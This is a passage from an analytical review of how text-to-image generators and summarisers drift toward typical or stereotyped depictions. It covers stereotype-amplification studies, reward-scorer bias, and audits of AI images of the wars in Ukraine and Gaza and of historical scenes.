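Most news items don't go through 100 rounds, so the first two or three passes matter more than where a chain would eventually settle. In the two-state example with sampling, the derelict theatre survives two passes 43% of the time. If a summary, a picture and a caption were each made from the original article instead, each would have a 64% chance of getting the detail right, compared with 30% for the caption at the end of a three-step chain. The figures are invented, but they show why it helps to go back to the article.

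Converting text to pictures and back can also turn an omission into a false claim. Suppose a summary of the Collingwood fire doesn't mention that the theatre was dilapidated, and an image generator draws a grand one. A captioning model given only that picture may then describe a magnificent theatre in flames, which is correct for the picture but not for the real building.

None of these experiments followed the facts of a real news story through a summary, a picture and a caption. Hintze and colleagues showed that long loops can lose almost everything about their subject, but the captions in their experiments had an artistic purpose. Dogan and colleagues showed that one round can replace many personal details, although they had instructed the captioning model to ignore most of them. A news caption that named the people and described the building would probably preserve more.

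### Retraining on model output

Feeding an output back as a prompt differs from using it to train a new model. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) blurs this distinction when it presents the study by Hintze and colleagues as a partial answer to what happens once AI trains on its own outputs. The loop in that study didn't change the models, so the earlier chain would have had no effect if the researchers had restarted from the prompt about the prime minister.

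Retraining can change the model's prior. Hintze and colleagues describe earlier research on model collapse, in which models trained on generated data lose variety as the rarest content disappears. This loss builds up from one model to the next, unlike mode collapse, which can occur in a single model.

A rare version of an event can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a model shows derelict theatres in 10% of its pictures of theatre fires, and a developer trains the next model on 20 of those pictures and nothing else. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of them shows a derelict theatre, which would leave the next model with no examples of that version to learn from. Larger samples make this much less likely, but they don't help if the program that generates the pictures favours the most probable ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of derelict theatres would fall from 10% to 1.2% in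 the first set of generated pictures. If the next model learned that share exactly and generated pictures at the same temperature, the share would fall to 0.015%.

Including real pictures in the training data limits the loss. If half of every new training set were pictures of real fires, and 10% of those showed fires in derelict theatres, such fires would always make up at least 5% of the training data.

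## How social stereotypes are reproduced and amplified

When a prompt doesn't describe the people in a picture, the generator has to settle their gender, ethnicity and clothing, just as it settles the condition of a theatre. Researchers often study these choices by comparing large sets of pictures with statistics about real people. They measure stereotype amplification as a difference:

amplification = the model's rate − the baseline rate

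Each rate is the share of pictures or people that fit the stereotype. A positive result means the model exaggerates the stereotype, and zero means the model reproduces the stereotype at its original strength.

The result depends on the baseline. Suppose a generator shows a man in 80% of its pictures for the prompt "a photo of a firefighter". The table compares this share with three baselines, using invented numbers.

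| Baseline | Share of men in the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All training images whose captions mention a firefighter | 70% | +10 points |
| Training images whose captions resemble the prompt | 80% | 0 points |
| Working firefighters | 90% | −10 points |

The two training baselines differ because of how people write captions. In this example, half of the captions state the firefighter's gender. People mention it more often when the firefighter is a woman, so men appear in 60% of the images with such captions and 80% of the others, or 70% overall. The prompt doesn't mention gender, so a model that had learned the training data perfectly would show 80% men. It would seem to exaggerate the stereotype compared with all the training images, and to understate it compared with the workforce.

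### An early demonstration and a reply

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared their demographics with US labour statistics. They used CLIP to compare each face with photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, and assigned it to the closest group. 99% of the generated software developers were classified as white, compared with 56% of real ones in the US. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were classified as women.

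The generated images reversed one difference in the workforce figures instead of exaggerating it. A larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but most of the generated chefs were white and most of the generated cooks were not. Bianchi and colleagues connect this with chefs' higher prestige and pay. If they are right, the generator followed a stereotype that the statistics contradict.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the method forced every face into one of two genders and one of three racial groups. The study also deliberately presented striking examples, so it doesn't show how common such large gaps are. It also found the problem in images without people. When a prompt didn't name a continent, 96% of the kitchens and 99% of the front doors looked most like those generated for North America.

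Prompts that asked for the opposite of a stereotype often failed to produce it. The prompt "a white poor person" still produced mostly people with darker skin, and a request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple house. IMPLICIT-Bench later found similar failures in Qwen-Image, a newer model.

A comparison with the workforce can't show whether a model exaggerates what it learned. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore compared Stable Diffusion with LAION, the public collection of captioned images used to train it. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and measured

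A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. The formula counts any move away from an equal split as amplification, whichever gender it favours. Women made up 10% of the engineers in the generated images and 25% of those in the training images, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The gap disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues looked only at images whose captions had no gender words. Women made up 10% of the engineers in those images, the same as in the generated ones, and 40% in images whose captions stated a gender. Captions for mechanics show why, as they mentioned gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men.

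Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. The captions containing "president" included the heads of a business association and a basketball team, while the prompt produced national leaders. The researchers therefore also selected the captions closest in wording to each prompt. These are the averages across occupations and prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
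| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Better matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. Amplification was low when the researchers used captions as prompts, partly because many captions specified a gender and the generator drew that gender 98% of the time. When they used only captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

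Some amplification remains unexplained. For prompts that asked for "a portrait photo", amplification was still 8.72 points with the best-matched captions. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't examine the training data of CLIP, which encodes prompts for Stable Diffusion and might add its own bias. Their average also excludes occupations that leaned toward one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones.

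The reply mainly changes the explanation for the pictures. Nine in ten of the engineers shown were still men, but the main reason seems to be that short prompts draw on a less varied part of the training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) cites the same mismatch between captions and prompts as a reason not to estimate a LAION baseline, and instead measures how bias changes with the sampling settings.

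### Which workforce, and which pictures?

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations. The share of women averaged 27 percentage points below the US workforce figure in version 1.5, 31 points below in SDXL and 20 points below in version 3 Medium.

Gupta and Brown call this gap amplification, but it combines two kinds of error. Women make up 48% of US scientists but appeared in only 1–18% of the pictures of scientists, which fits the stereotype of a male scientist. They make up 92% of hair stylists but appeared in 31% of SDXL's pictures of them. Exaggerating the stereotype would have produced more female hair stylists, so a general default toward men explains this better. Across the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female, 58% of the pictures showed men.

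An occupation's name may also match several official categories. Women are about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used an average of 46% for "cleaner", and the generators showed 8–20% women, which is below all three figures. The result for scientists is less secure. Women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists, so a generator that depicts physicists when prompted for "scientist" could show 18% women and be close to the actual share in that field.

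Studies also differ in which country's labour data they use for comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures for 75 professions with US and global labour data. With either baseline, the pictures significantly amplified the share of men in stereotypically male jobs but showed no significant amplification in stereotypically female ones. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) used official German employment statistics to put their results for five generators in context. They also collected people's judgments of bias, which agreed only partly with the standard measures.

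*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared generated images with published pictures found through Google image search. It covered 160 topics, using 16,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1, and 8,000 from Google. When prompts described a place favourably, for example as beautiful or rich, 99% of the generated images showed Western settings. About 62% of the Google images did, and another 30% showed Asia. Google's results also had much less racial bias, but still associated negative actions, attributes and emotions with men.

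The study included some kinds of event, and all of Stable Diffusion's wedding pictures and 94% of its funeral pictures had Western settings. This bias could produce false details in a picture of a real wedding in Jakarta. Porikli and Porikli give no separate Google figures for weddings or funerals, so the amount of amplification is unknown. Some of their figures also conflict. They write that over 90% of the "terrorist" pictures from both generators showed Middle Eastern people, but their table gives 67% for Flux-1.

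### Clothing and nationality

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used prompts that named a country and an ordinary activity. The prompts covered 206 nationalities and five activities: cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also known as Nano Banana Pro) each made one image per combination, for a total of 2,060.

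At least one person wore traditional attire in 28.4% of the images. The share was 31.1% for DALL-E 3 and 25.7% for the newer Gemini model. The share was 65.0% for countries in South Asia and 70.4% for those in the Middle East and North Africa. In 15.9% of the jogging and soccer images, someone wore clothes impractical for the sport.

These figures don't measure amplification, because the study had no data on what people in each country wear for each activity. Traditional clothes may be common in some kitchens and cafés. The sports images are better evidence of a stereotype, since few people jog in robes, but Alsudais also counted suits and other formal clothes as impractical. Group scenes had more chances to qualify than the laptop scenes, which showed one person. The results for individual countries are unreliable because each combination had only one image. Alsudais made ten more images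 for one combination that had already met both criteria, and nine of them also met both.

Some of the traditional clothing may come from OpenAI's software, which expands the user's prompt before DALL-E 3 generates an image. It expanded one prompt for a Saudi couple cooking at home into a description of a couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the expanded prompts that led to images with traditional clothing and in 16.6% of the others.

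This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rewriting. The word appeared in 88% of the expanded prompts for cooking, where it could also describe a dish, but in only 4% of those for soccer. Yet 23% of the soccer images from the two generators showed someone in traditional attire, sometimes a spectator. The rewriting can't explain most of these images, so the generators must also associate some nationalities with such clothes.

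### Bias in automated image scoring

Developers use automated scores to compare generators, train them and select the best of several images. Alsudais had three models score how well each image matched its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to images with traditional attire, although the original prompts didn't specify it.

| Scorer | Images with traditional attire | Other images |
|---|---|---|
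| CLIP | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| ALIGN | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 74.4 |

When Alsudais removed the country's name from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave slightly higher scores to the other images. These two models therefore seem to have treated the clothes as a sign of nationality. But the two groups of images covered different mixes of countries, and the scores may reflect the countries' names or other features of the pictures. A stronger test would compare images for the same country that differ only in clothing.

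Roy and colleagues mostly tested what such scores reward, and found that several scorers rated a typical subject higher than a correct picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also examined what happens when a program is used to raise the score. The program generates a picture, scores it, adjusts the starting noise and repeats, without changing the generator. The prompts didn't mention race or gender. When the program used the preference-trained scorers ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the pictures that initially showed Black people were eventually classified as showing white people. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures that initially showed women were eventually classified as showing men.

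The scores for pictures of people at work also correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. A scorer with this tendency would disadvantage a correct picture of a female mechanic.

Choosing the best of several pictures can greatly increase an imbalance. Suppose a generator shows women in half of its pictures of mechanics, and a scorer always rates the pictures of men higher. If a program makes four pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, the picture it keeps will show a woman only when all four do, which happens about 6% of the time.

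*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) complicates the claim that scorers prefer certain groups. It altered features such as skin tone in small steps within the same image, and reports that scores fell whichever way the features changed. It concludes that the scorers prefer original pixels to edited ones. In a test that compares edited with unedited pictures, this could look like a preference for certain groups. The finding doesn't readily explain why so many people's apparent race changed in the experiment that raised the score, because that experiment generated new pictures.

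*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds a bias toward attractive faces whichever caption the researchers used. The paper notes that some edits may simply have produced better pictures than others, and also tests the scorers on real photographs.

People may share some of the scorers' preferences. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 prompts. This reduced their index of stereotyping by 51–69%, depending on the type of prompt. But the 17 people they interviewed often felt the stereotyped images were closer to what they had expected. If raters reward pictures that match their expectations, preference training could strengthen the stereotypes.

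### When the people in an event are known

A stereotyped choice becomes a factual error when the picture is supposed to show a known person, such as the woman who led the crew at a particular fire. A model that doesn't amplify stereotypes can still make this error, just as a set of pictures with the right overall share of derelict theatres could still show individual fires inaccurately.

Adding variety without regard to the event also causes errors. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that in February 2024 Google's Gemini app produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era and of non-white American Founding Fathers. Google stopped the app from generating images of people. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the app's biased and offensive responses were "completely unacceptable".

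Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He distinguished requests for football players in general, where users may want variety, from requests for people in particular historical settings. The false pictures of soldiers were less typical than the real soldiers, so they are not examples of drift toward the prototype.

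In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem for 756 groups of participants in historical events. They used a language model to label each group's gender or racial make-up from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 labels and judged about 93% correct. The researchers then asked image generators to show the faces of representative participants and used a classifier to label the faces. The table gives DALL-E 3's accuracy on race.

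| Prompt | Most common racial group | All racial groups present |
|---|---|---|
| Names the event and the participants | 77.4% | 64.9% |
| Also asks for diverse racial groups | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| Also adds facts drawn from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% |

The scores in the middle column make the pictures seem more accurate than they were. Each of seven racial groups is scored separately, so a picture with the wrong majority group is wrong on two groups but can still be right on the other five and score 71%. The fall from 77.4% to 72.3% is therefore substantial.

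Even when the prompt didn't ask for diversity, DALL-E 3's pictures included an average of 1.3 more racial groups than Wan and colleagues had recorded for the event. The classifier may have mislabelled some faces. OpenAI's prompt rewriting could also have contributed, since Alsudais found that it often added the word "diverse". Wan and colleagues don't report whether the remaining errors followed stereotypes, so their study measures factual accuracy but can't separate drift from other mistakes.

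Asking an image generator to avoid stereotypes can also reduce variety. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, generated 8,000 pictures of objects, some of them meant for a particular group, such as a car for women. In 26.6% of the combinations of object, generator and group, all 20 pictures had the same value for some attribute, such as rose gold for the color of women's laptops. Instructions to avoid stereotypes made the pictures for different groups more alike but reduced the variety within each group. The instructions replaced one default with another, and neither would help a user who needed a picture of one particular woman's car.

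## What AI images of wars and other real events get wrong

The prompts behind the Facebook images are unknown, but researchers who audit image generators write their own prompts. If they also have a record of the event, they can attribute a change they didn't request to the generator or to software that rewrites the prompt. In many audits of war images, however, researchers request only a general scene from a war, and few audits include a detailed record to compare the images with.

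### Comparing an image with a record

The most common method is coding, in which people note which visual elements on a fixed list, such as soldiers, ruins or flags, appear in each image. Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025), in *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, tested their list on 35 images, with two people coding each image separately. The coders agreed almost perfectly on whether an image showed people but poorly on its most salient objects or subjects (a Cohen's kappa of 0.32), and the researchers dropped that item. This made the coding more reliable but less informative about drift, because the objects in a scene are often its event-specific details. Even when coders record that an image shows ruins, the coding doesn't usually establish whether they are the ruins of the right building.

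*FAGER* (2026) checks generated pictures against a checklist of known facts about the subject. A language model proposes facts that a picture should show, and a program refines them using reference images and turns them into questions. A vision-language model answers the questions about the generated picture. For the prompt "A molecule of Ethanol", an older automatic metric gave incorrect pictures higher scores, while the checklist identified the correct one.

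Checklists miss invented details that nobody thought to ask about, such as the helicopter in the Facebook image of the army accident. They can also fail a genuine photograph, such as one taken from the street that doesn't show whether a theatre's roof has collapsed. Some questions are hard to answer even with a clear picture. For *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), researchers had to identify the landmarks in generated pictures of places, and used an AI search tool for some of them.

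A single overall score is quicker but gives less detail. *A Test-time Actor-Critic Approach to News Images Generation* (2026) asks a model to rate from 1 to 5 how accurately a picture captures an article's key attributes without adding important elements. A score of 3 could mean that the picture omitted, replaced or invented something. In one example, a language model wrote an image prompt from the headline "Surfers Share Waves With Blue Whale in Dana Point". It added powerful waves, mist and dramatic light, none of which the headline mentions, so the scene was already more spectacular before the image was generated.

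Researchers can also measure typicality without a list of details, by comparing the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that a model such as CLIP gives to pictures. The average embedding of a category is its centroid, m. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) measures the distance of a picture x from the centroid as

d(x, m) = 1 − cos(x, m)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The mean of the squared distances shows how varied a set of pictures is. Using a similar distance, *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) found in qualitative tests that pictures looked less typical of their category as the distance increased.

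Researchers could look for drift by calculating the centroid of photographs of many theatre fires, then comparing its distance from a photograph of the real event with its distance from the generated picture. If the photograph of the Austral were at 0.40 and the generated picture at 0.25, the picture would be 0.15 closer to the average theatre fire. This difference wouldn't show which detail had changed, and a different camera angle or better lighting could also produce it. Equal distances wouldn't show that the picture was accurate either, because many different buildings can be equally far from the average.

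### An audit of 41 Ukrainian places

*Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025) compares pictures of Ukrainian cities and towns generated by Midjourney, which is made by a US company, and Kandinsky, which is made by the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber. The study covers 41 places with different experiences of the war. Russia had destroyed and occupied some, and had occupied others without doing much damage. Others had been damaged but not occupied, or had escaped relatively lightly.

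Each prompt asked for "a professional photo" of a city under attack, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO, such as "Generate a professional photo of the city of Avdiivka under attack by Russia." The cities, three conditions and two actors made 246 combinations for each generator. The researchers had planned to include Ukraine as a third actor but dropped it because Kandinsky blocked prompts containing the word "Ukraine". They made the images in the first two weeks of March 2024.

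Half of these prompts describe events that never happened, because NATO has not attacked, occupied or liberated any Ukrainian city. Makhortykh and Bareikytė included NATO because it features in Kremlin disinformation, which might have entered the training data. Some of the prompts about Russia also describe fictional events, such as the occupation of Kyiv or Lviv. Such prompts can reveal a generator's defaults, but there is no real event to compare the pictures with.

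Midjourney produced images for every prompt. Kandinsky refused 49% of them, including every prompt about Russian attacks, so the only attacks it depicted were imaginary ones by NATO.

The researchers coded nine kinds of content, including ruins, combat, religious symbols, military machines and people. Ruins were the most common element in both sets and made up more than 70% of the elements coded in Kandinsky's images. This is a share of elements rather than images, so if 100 images all showed ruins and 40 of them also showed a church, ruins would make up 71% of the elements. The figure also combines images of places the war had destroyed with images of places it had barely damaged, so it measures how often ruins recurred more than how often they were inaccurate.

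Kandinsky and Midjourney both rarely showed people and hardly ever showed anyone dead or wounded. Both also favoured views from above, as if from a drone. In other respects they differed greatly. Kandinsky most often showed ruins, followed by religious symbols, usually Orthodox churches, and its images were mostly grey and gloomy. Midjourney showed more combat, people, tanks and helicopters, in bright colours, and more than 30% of its images used a ground-level view. These differences count against the claim that AI produces a uniform image of war, although two generators are too few to show how much generators vary in general.

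The most striking errors were in images of places that Russia had both destroyed and occupied, such as Mariupol and Popasna. When the prompt described these cities as occupied by Russia, Midjourney showed no destruction and mainly produced attractive pictures of intact cities with Orthodox churches. It also added snow-capped mountains to pictures of cities in southern Ukraine, where the researchers note that no such landscape exists. The intact buildings are consistent with drift, because intact cities are more typical than destroyed ones. It isn't clear that the invented mountains make a city more typical, though they may be typical of scenic photographs.

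### Why "occupied" may have produced intact cities

The words "under attack" make a picture of a peaceful street unlikely. "Occupied" mainly describes who controls a place and leaves the condition of its buildings open, so the generator falls back on its default. Midjourney's images fit this explanation, because combat appeared consistently when the prompts mentioned an attack and was largely absent when they mentioned occupation or liberation.

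The images also varied with the actor named in the prompt. Prompts about Russian occupation and Russian liberation both produced few ruins and more churches, while prompts about NATO produced more military machines. Makhortykh and Bareikytė suggest that the generators associated Russia with Orthodox Christianity and NATO with military technology. Ukraine has many Orthodox churches, so a church is plausible in a picture of occupied Mariupol, but an undamaged city around it is an error. The phrase "a professional photo" may have made the scenes more attractive, but it was in every prompt, so it can't explain the difference between images of attack and images of occupation.

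The phrase "under attack by Russia" therefore seems to have produced a city in battle, while "occupied by Russia" produced something closer to a Russian city on a fine day. Whether the second picture counts as drift toward the prototype depends on the category it is compared with. A picture of an intact Mariupol is typical for a city but unusual for a war. Researchers need to choose the category before they see the images, or they could describe both ruins and intact streets as drift.

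Another possible explanation is that most photographs of Mariupol in Midjourney's training data may have been taken before the 2022 siege, so the generator could have been showing the city as it used to be, not a typical city. Researchers could test this by asking for Mariupol without mentioning the war, Mariupol "in ruins" under occupation, and an unnamed occupied city. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) used a similar control, prompting two generators for street views of each US state, each state capital and simply "USA", with 150 images per prompt from each generator.

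Chance may also have affected the results, since a generator can return different pictures for the same prompt. For this reason, Makhortykh and Bareikytė say their observations about particular places can hardly be generalised. They also describe the audit as a historical record, because generators and their safeguards change.

### Other images of recent wars

Nataliia Laba's *Engine for the imagination?* (2024) examined Midjourney's images of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. According to Elhosary's *Pixels of Prejudice* (2025), Laba found that the images emphasised fighting, destruction and detachment, and mostly showed men, from a distance.

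Laba and colleagues later tested Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion with 23 prompts on one day in August 2024. Some prompts asked for a scene from the war in Ukraine, some took a Ukrainian or Russian point of view, and others asked for something imaginary, such as a film poster. Of the 156 images that included people, 66% showed soldiers. Almost all the destruction shown was in urban areas, though the war has also affected the countryside. Russian flags appeared in four of the 200 images and Ukrainian flags in 28, sometimes even when the prompt took a Russian point of view.

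When asked for a scene from the war, Midjourney mostly showed combat, whereas Firefly refused. Firefly rejected more than half of the prompts and often set the pictures it did make in peaceful countryside. These differences may come from company rules as much as from training data. Laba and colleagues found almost no death or injury in the images, but they couldn't tell whether the companies had blocked such content in the prompt, during generation or afterwards. An image that leaves out the dead because of a safety filter may look typical, but the omission isn't evidence of what the model had learned.

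These prompts described a whole war, so most of the images had no particular event to get wrong. Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026), in *Visualizing conflict*, came closer to testing event-specific detail. They used 28 photographs of the Israel–Hamas war from The Guardian and Al Jazeera, published between October 2023 and January 2024. They gave each photograph's caption to two image generators, DALL-E and DeepAI, and made one image with each. Then 178 journalism students rated the images for realism, aesthetics and impact, and the researchers analysed the ten highest-rated from each generator.

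These images focused on civilians among ruins, especially mothers and children, and didn't show Israeli or Hamas fighters. Two of the DALL-E images had inscriptions identifying buildings in Gaza, but the researchers thought the settings were generally so unspecific that they were "transferable to almost any Middle Eastern context". If the original photographs showed more recognisable places, the generated images lost detail specific to the event. The selection may have exaggerated this loss, because students might have given higher ratings to images that looked like familiar war photographs. The captions also matter, because a generator was unlikely to add soldiers if the caption described a mother and child and didn't mention soldiers.

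Because each generated image had an original photograph, Theodosiou and colleagues could have tested this more directly by listing the details in each photograph, marking those that the caption mentioned, and counting how many of each kind appeared in the generated image. But they visually analyzed only the generated images, so they can't separate details that the caption left out from details that the generator ignored.

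Elhosary used DALL-E 3 to make 1,200 images on seven news topics, including the Gaza war, terrorism and migration. Of these, 32.6% fully matched the prompt, 52.7% partly matched and 14.6% didn't match. These figures may understate DALL-E 3's accuracy, because an image could count as a partial match if it added something unrequested, which is hard to avoid when the prompt is short. Also, 230 of the 300 prompts were attempts to counter biases seen in earlier images, and the four images for each prompt were nearly alike.

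In one of Elhosary's comparisons, DALL-E 3 depicted the Syrian refugee crisis with a dishevelled man holding a child in a dusty place. When Elhosary changed only the nationality to Ukrainian, the model showed a mother in a clean, orderly scene. Both kinds of scene must exist among refugees from either country, so these defaults would misrepresent, for example, a Syrian mother in a well-run shelter or a Ukrainian father in a ruined village.

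*Visual news values in the age of AI* (2026) examines how image generators simulate photojournalism by reproducing its usual news values, the qualities that make something newsworthy. Theodosiou and colleagues list negativity, impact and aesthetic appeal among them. This suggests that AI images can drift toward the typical news photograph, which may differ from the typical event. Many theatre fires are probably small, but newspapers have more reason to print photographs of large ones, so a generator trained on those photographs may show a small fire as a large one.

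### Historical scenes

The difference between typical events and typical pictures is clearest in images of the past. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, used three image generators to depict people doing 100 ordinary activities in ten periods, from the 17th century to the 21st. They made ten images for each combination of generator, activity and period, or 30,000 in all. The prompts, such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century", did not mention style.

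A classifier sorted the images into styles such as painting, engraving and photography, and the researchers recorded the share of images in the most common style. For the 17th century, 93% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) looked like engravings, while 86–88% of those from the other two generators looked like paintings. For the 1930s, 73–79% of each generator's images were monochrome, like many surviving photographs from that decade.

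De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić then changed the SDXL prompts to request photorealism and discourage monochrome. These are the most common styles before and after the change:

| Period | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Engraving, 93% | Engraving, 83% |
| 1910s | Monochrome, 73% | Painting, 78% |
| 1930s | Monochrome, 73% | Painting, 51% |
| 1950s | Monochrome, 66% | Illustration, 82% |

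In the 20th-century decades shown here, the new prompt removed one default style but often introduced another instead of the photographic style the researchers had requested. An unrequested style isn't necessarily a factual error, since an engraving of a 17th-century farmer may still show the right tools and clothes.

Anachronisms are one kind of error in AI images of the past. To find them, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had a language model suggest objects that might wrongly appear, such as headphones in the 18th century, and write a question about each one. Three AI models then answered the questions for each image by vote. Stable Diffusion 3 produced the most anachronisms of the generators tested, with 20% of its images of the 19th century and 25% of its images of the 1930s flagged. The true rates could be quite different, since the procedure agreed with human judgments only 75% of the time.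 It could also miss any anachronism that the language model hadn't suggested.

Headphones in the 18th century are good evidence of drift, because the prompt states the period and the generator still shows the modern way of listening to music. Audio devices were also among the objects that nearly always appeared in the image when the language model had suggested them. But De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić illustrate only modern objects in earlier scenes, so their examples don't show whether the opposite error, such as a quill pen in a 1990s office, was rarer.

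De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also compared the gender and race of the people in the images with estimates from GPT-4o, because no historical data covered all the activities and periods. By these estimates, the image generator FLUX.1 showed too many men in scenes of cooking and dining from earlier centuries. The estimates may contain stereotypes, so a difference between them and the images doesn't show which is more historically accurate.

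### Real memories and newer generators

In *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) took a three-minute segment from each of 82 interviews in which members of diaspora communities described real events, and turned it into six pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They used two systems to prepare the text. One summarised the segment as a continuous story, while the other divided it into six remembered scenes, added historical context and checked the facts.

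An AI judge gave the results two scores from 1 to 5, one for avoiding clichés of refugee imagery, such as isolated figures, borders and dark rooms, and another for showing the specific objects, places and gestures in the testimony. Separate scores are useful because a picture can avoid the clichés and still not show what the testimony describes.

| Measure | Continuous summary | Separate scenes |
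|---|---|---|
| Text contains scenes ready to illustrate | 2.62 | 4.82 |
| Images avoid refugee clichés | 3.45 | 3.78 |
| Images show details specific to the testimony | 3.90 | 3.97 |

Dividing the story into scenes made the text a much better basis for pictures, but the pictures improved only a little, and more in avoiding clichés than in showing specific details. Park and colleagues conclude that the image generator is a bottleneck. This is plausible, but the text and image scores measure different things, so a large gain in one doesn't have to produce an equal gain in the other. The judge was also a Google model, and no historians or interviewees rated the pictures. Safety filters left 16 of the 82 interviews without a complete set of images, which may have removed some of the most violent memories from the comparison.

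Researchers testing still newer generators have mostly studied different questions. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) covers GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2, Grok Imagen 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Flash. In one part, researchers asked each generator whether a claim was true. Three had to answer with a picture, using symbols or labels if necessary, while Nano Banana 2 answered in text. A generator could pass by writing "false" across a picture, even if it could not draw the real event accurately. The benchmarks described earlier show that newer generators still fail on many prompts about recent news, but not whether their errors make events look more typical. An updated Ukraine audit would be needed to find out whether current generators still show Mariupol intact.

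### The comparison with press photography

Press photographers and editors also return to the same subjects. Theodosiou and colleagues trace the ruins, mothers and anguished faces in their images to a long tradition of war photography. If an audit finds many ruins in AI images, the images may therefore be an accurate imitation of press photography.

The audit of 41 places includes no photographs for comparison, but Laba and colleagues review studies of press images that offer a rough baseline. In Young and Omosun's study of the war in Ukraine, the share of photographs with rubble in the background varied widely between news outlets. The last row gives the share of Laba and colleagues' generated images set in scenes of destruction.

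| Set of images | Share showing rubble or destruction |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | 42% |
| The New York Times | 33% |
| A Ukrainian outlet | 14% |
| A Russian outlet | 2% |
| Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion | 35.5% |

The generated images showed destruction about as often as the two Western newspapers did, though slightly less often than The Guardian. They seem to show it more often than the Ukrainian outlet, by over 20 percentage points. The categories don't match exactly, and the prompts affect the result, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that generators show far more destruction than the press.

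The absence of the dead and wounded is harder to judge. Laba and colleagues contrast their images with newspaper coverage of other wars, in which 23–40% of photographs were graphic in some way. But they also cite a study of Russian and Ukrainian news sites in which only 1–2% of images showed wounded or dead people. By that standard, generated images without casualties are close to normal. Editors leave out casualties for reasons that include taste and loyalty to their own side.

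The objection is therefore a good reply to the charge that AI images are repetitive or sanitised, but a weaker one to the charge that they lose the details of an event. Photographs of ruined apartment blocks may look much alike, but each shows a particular block, with its own balconies and damage. Even if the photographer chose a misleading angle or an editor attached the wrong caption, someone who knows the street can still check the picture against it. A generated image of Mariupol provides no such evidence of a particular place, even when the amount of rubble is accurate.

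News organisations also use stock photographs that don't show the event in the story, such as a picture of an anonymous shopper above an article on inflation. Replacing one of these with an AI image loses no event-specific detail, because the original had none. Replacing a photograph of the Austral or of a street in Popasna loses much more.

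## What text models drop or change when they summarize news

A model that summarises a news article receives the article itself, whereas an image generator often has only a short prompt. Missing information therefore explains fewer of the summariser's errors. It can still lose an unusual detail, because its output depends on its prior as well as the article. For two competing words, a and b, Bayes' rule gives

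P(a | s, c) / P(b | s, c) = [P(a | c) / P(b | c)] × [P(s | a, c) / P(s | b, c)]

Here s is the source article, and c is the rest of the prompt and the summary so far. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds of a over b, and the second is the strength of the article's evidence for a. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but a well-trained one should produce similar results.

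Suppose an article favours "abandoned" over "historic" by 30 to 1. If the prior favours "historic" by 9 to 1, "abandoned" has a probability of 77%. If the prior favours "historic" by 99 to 1, that probability is only 23%, so an article has to state a fact more clearly the more unexpected it is.

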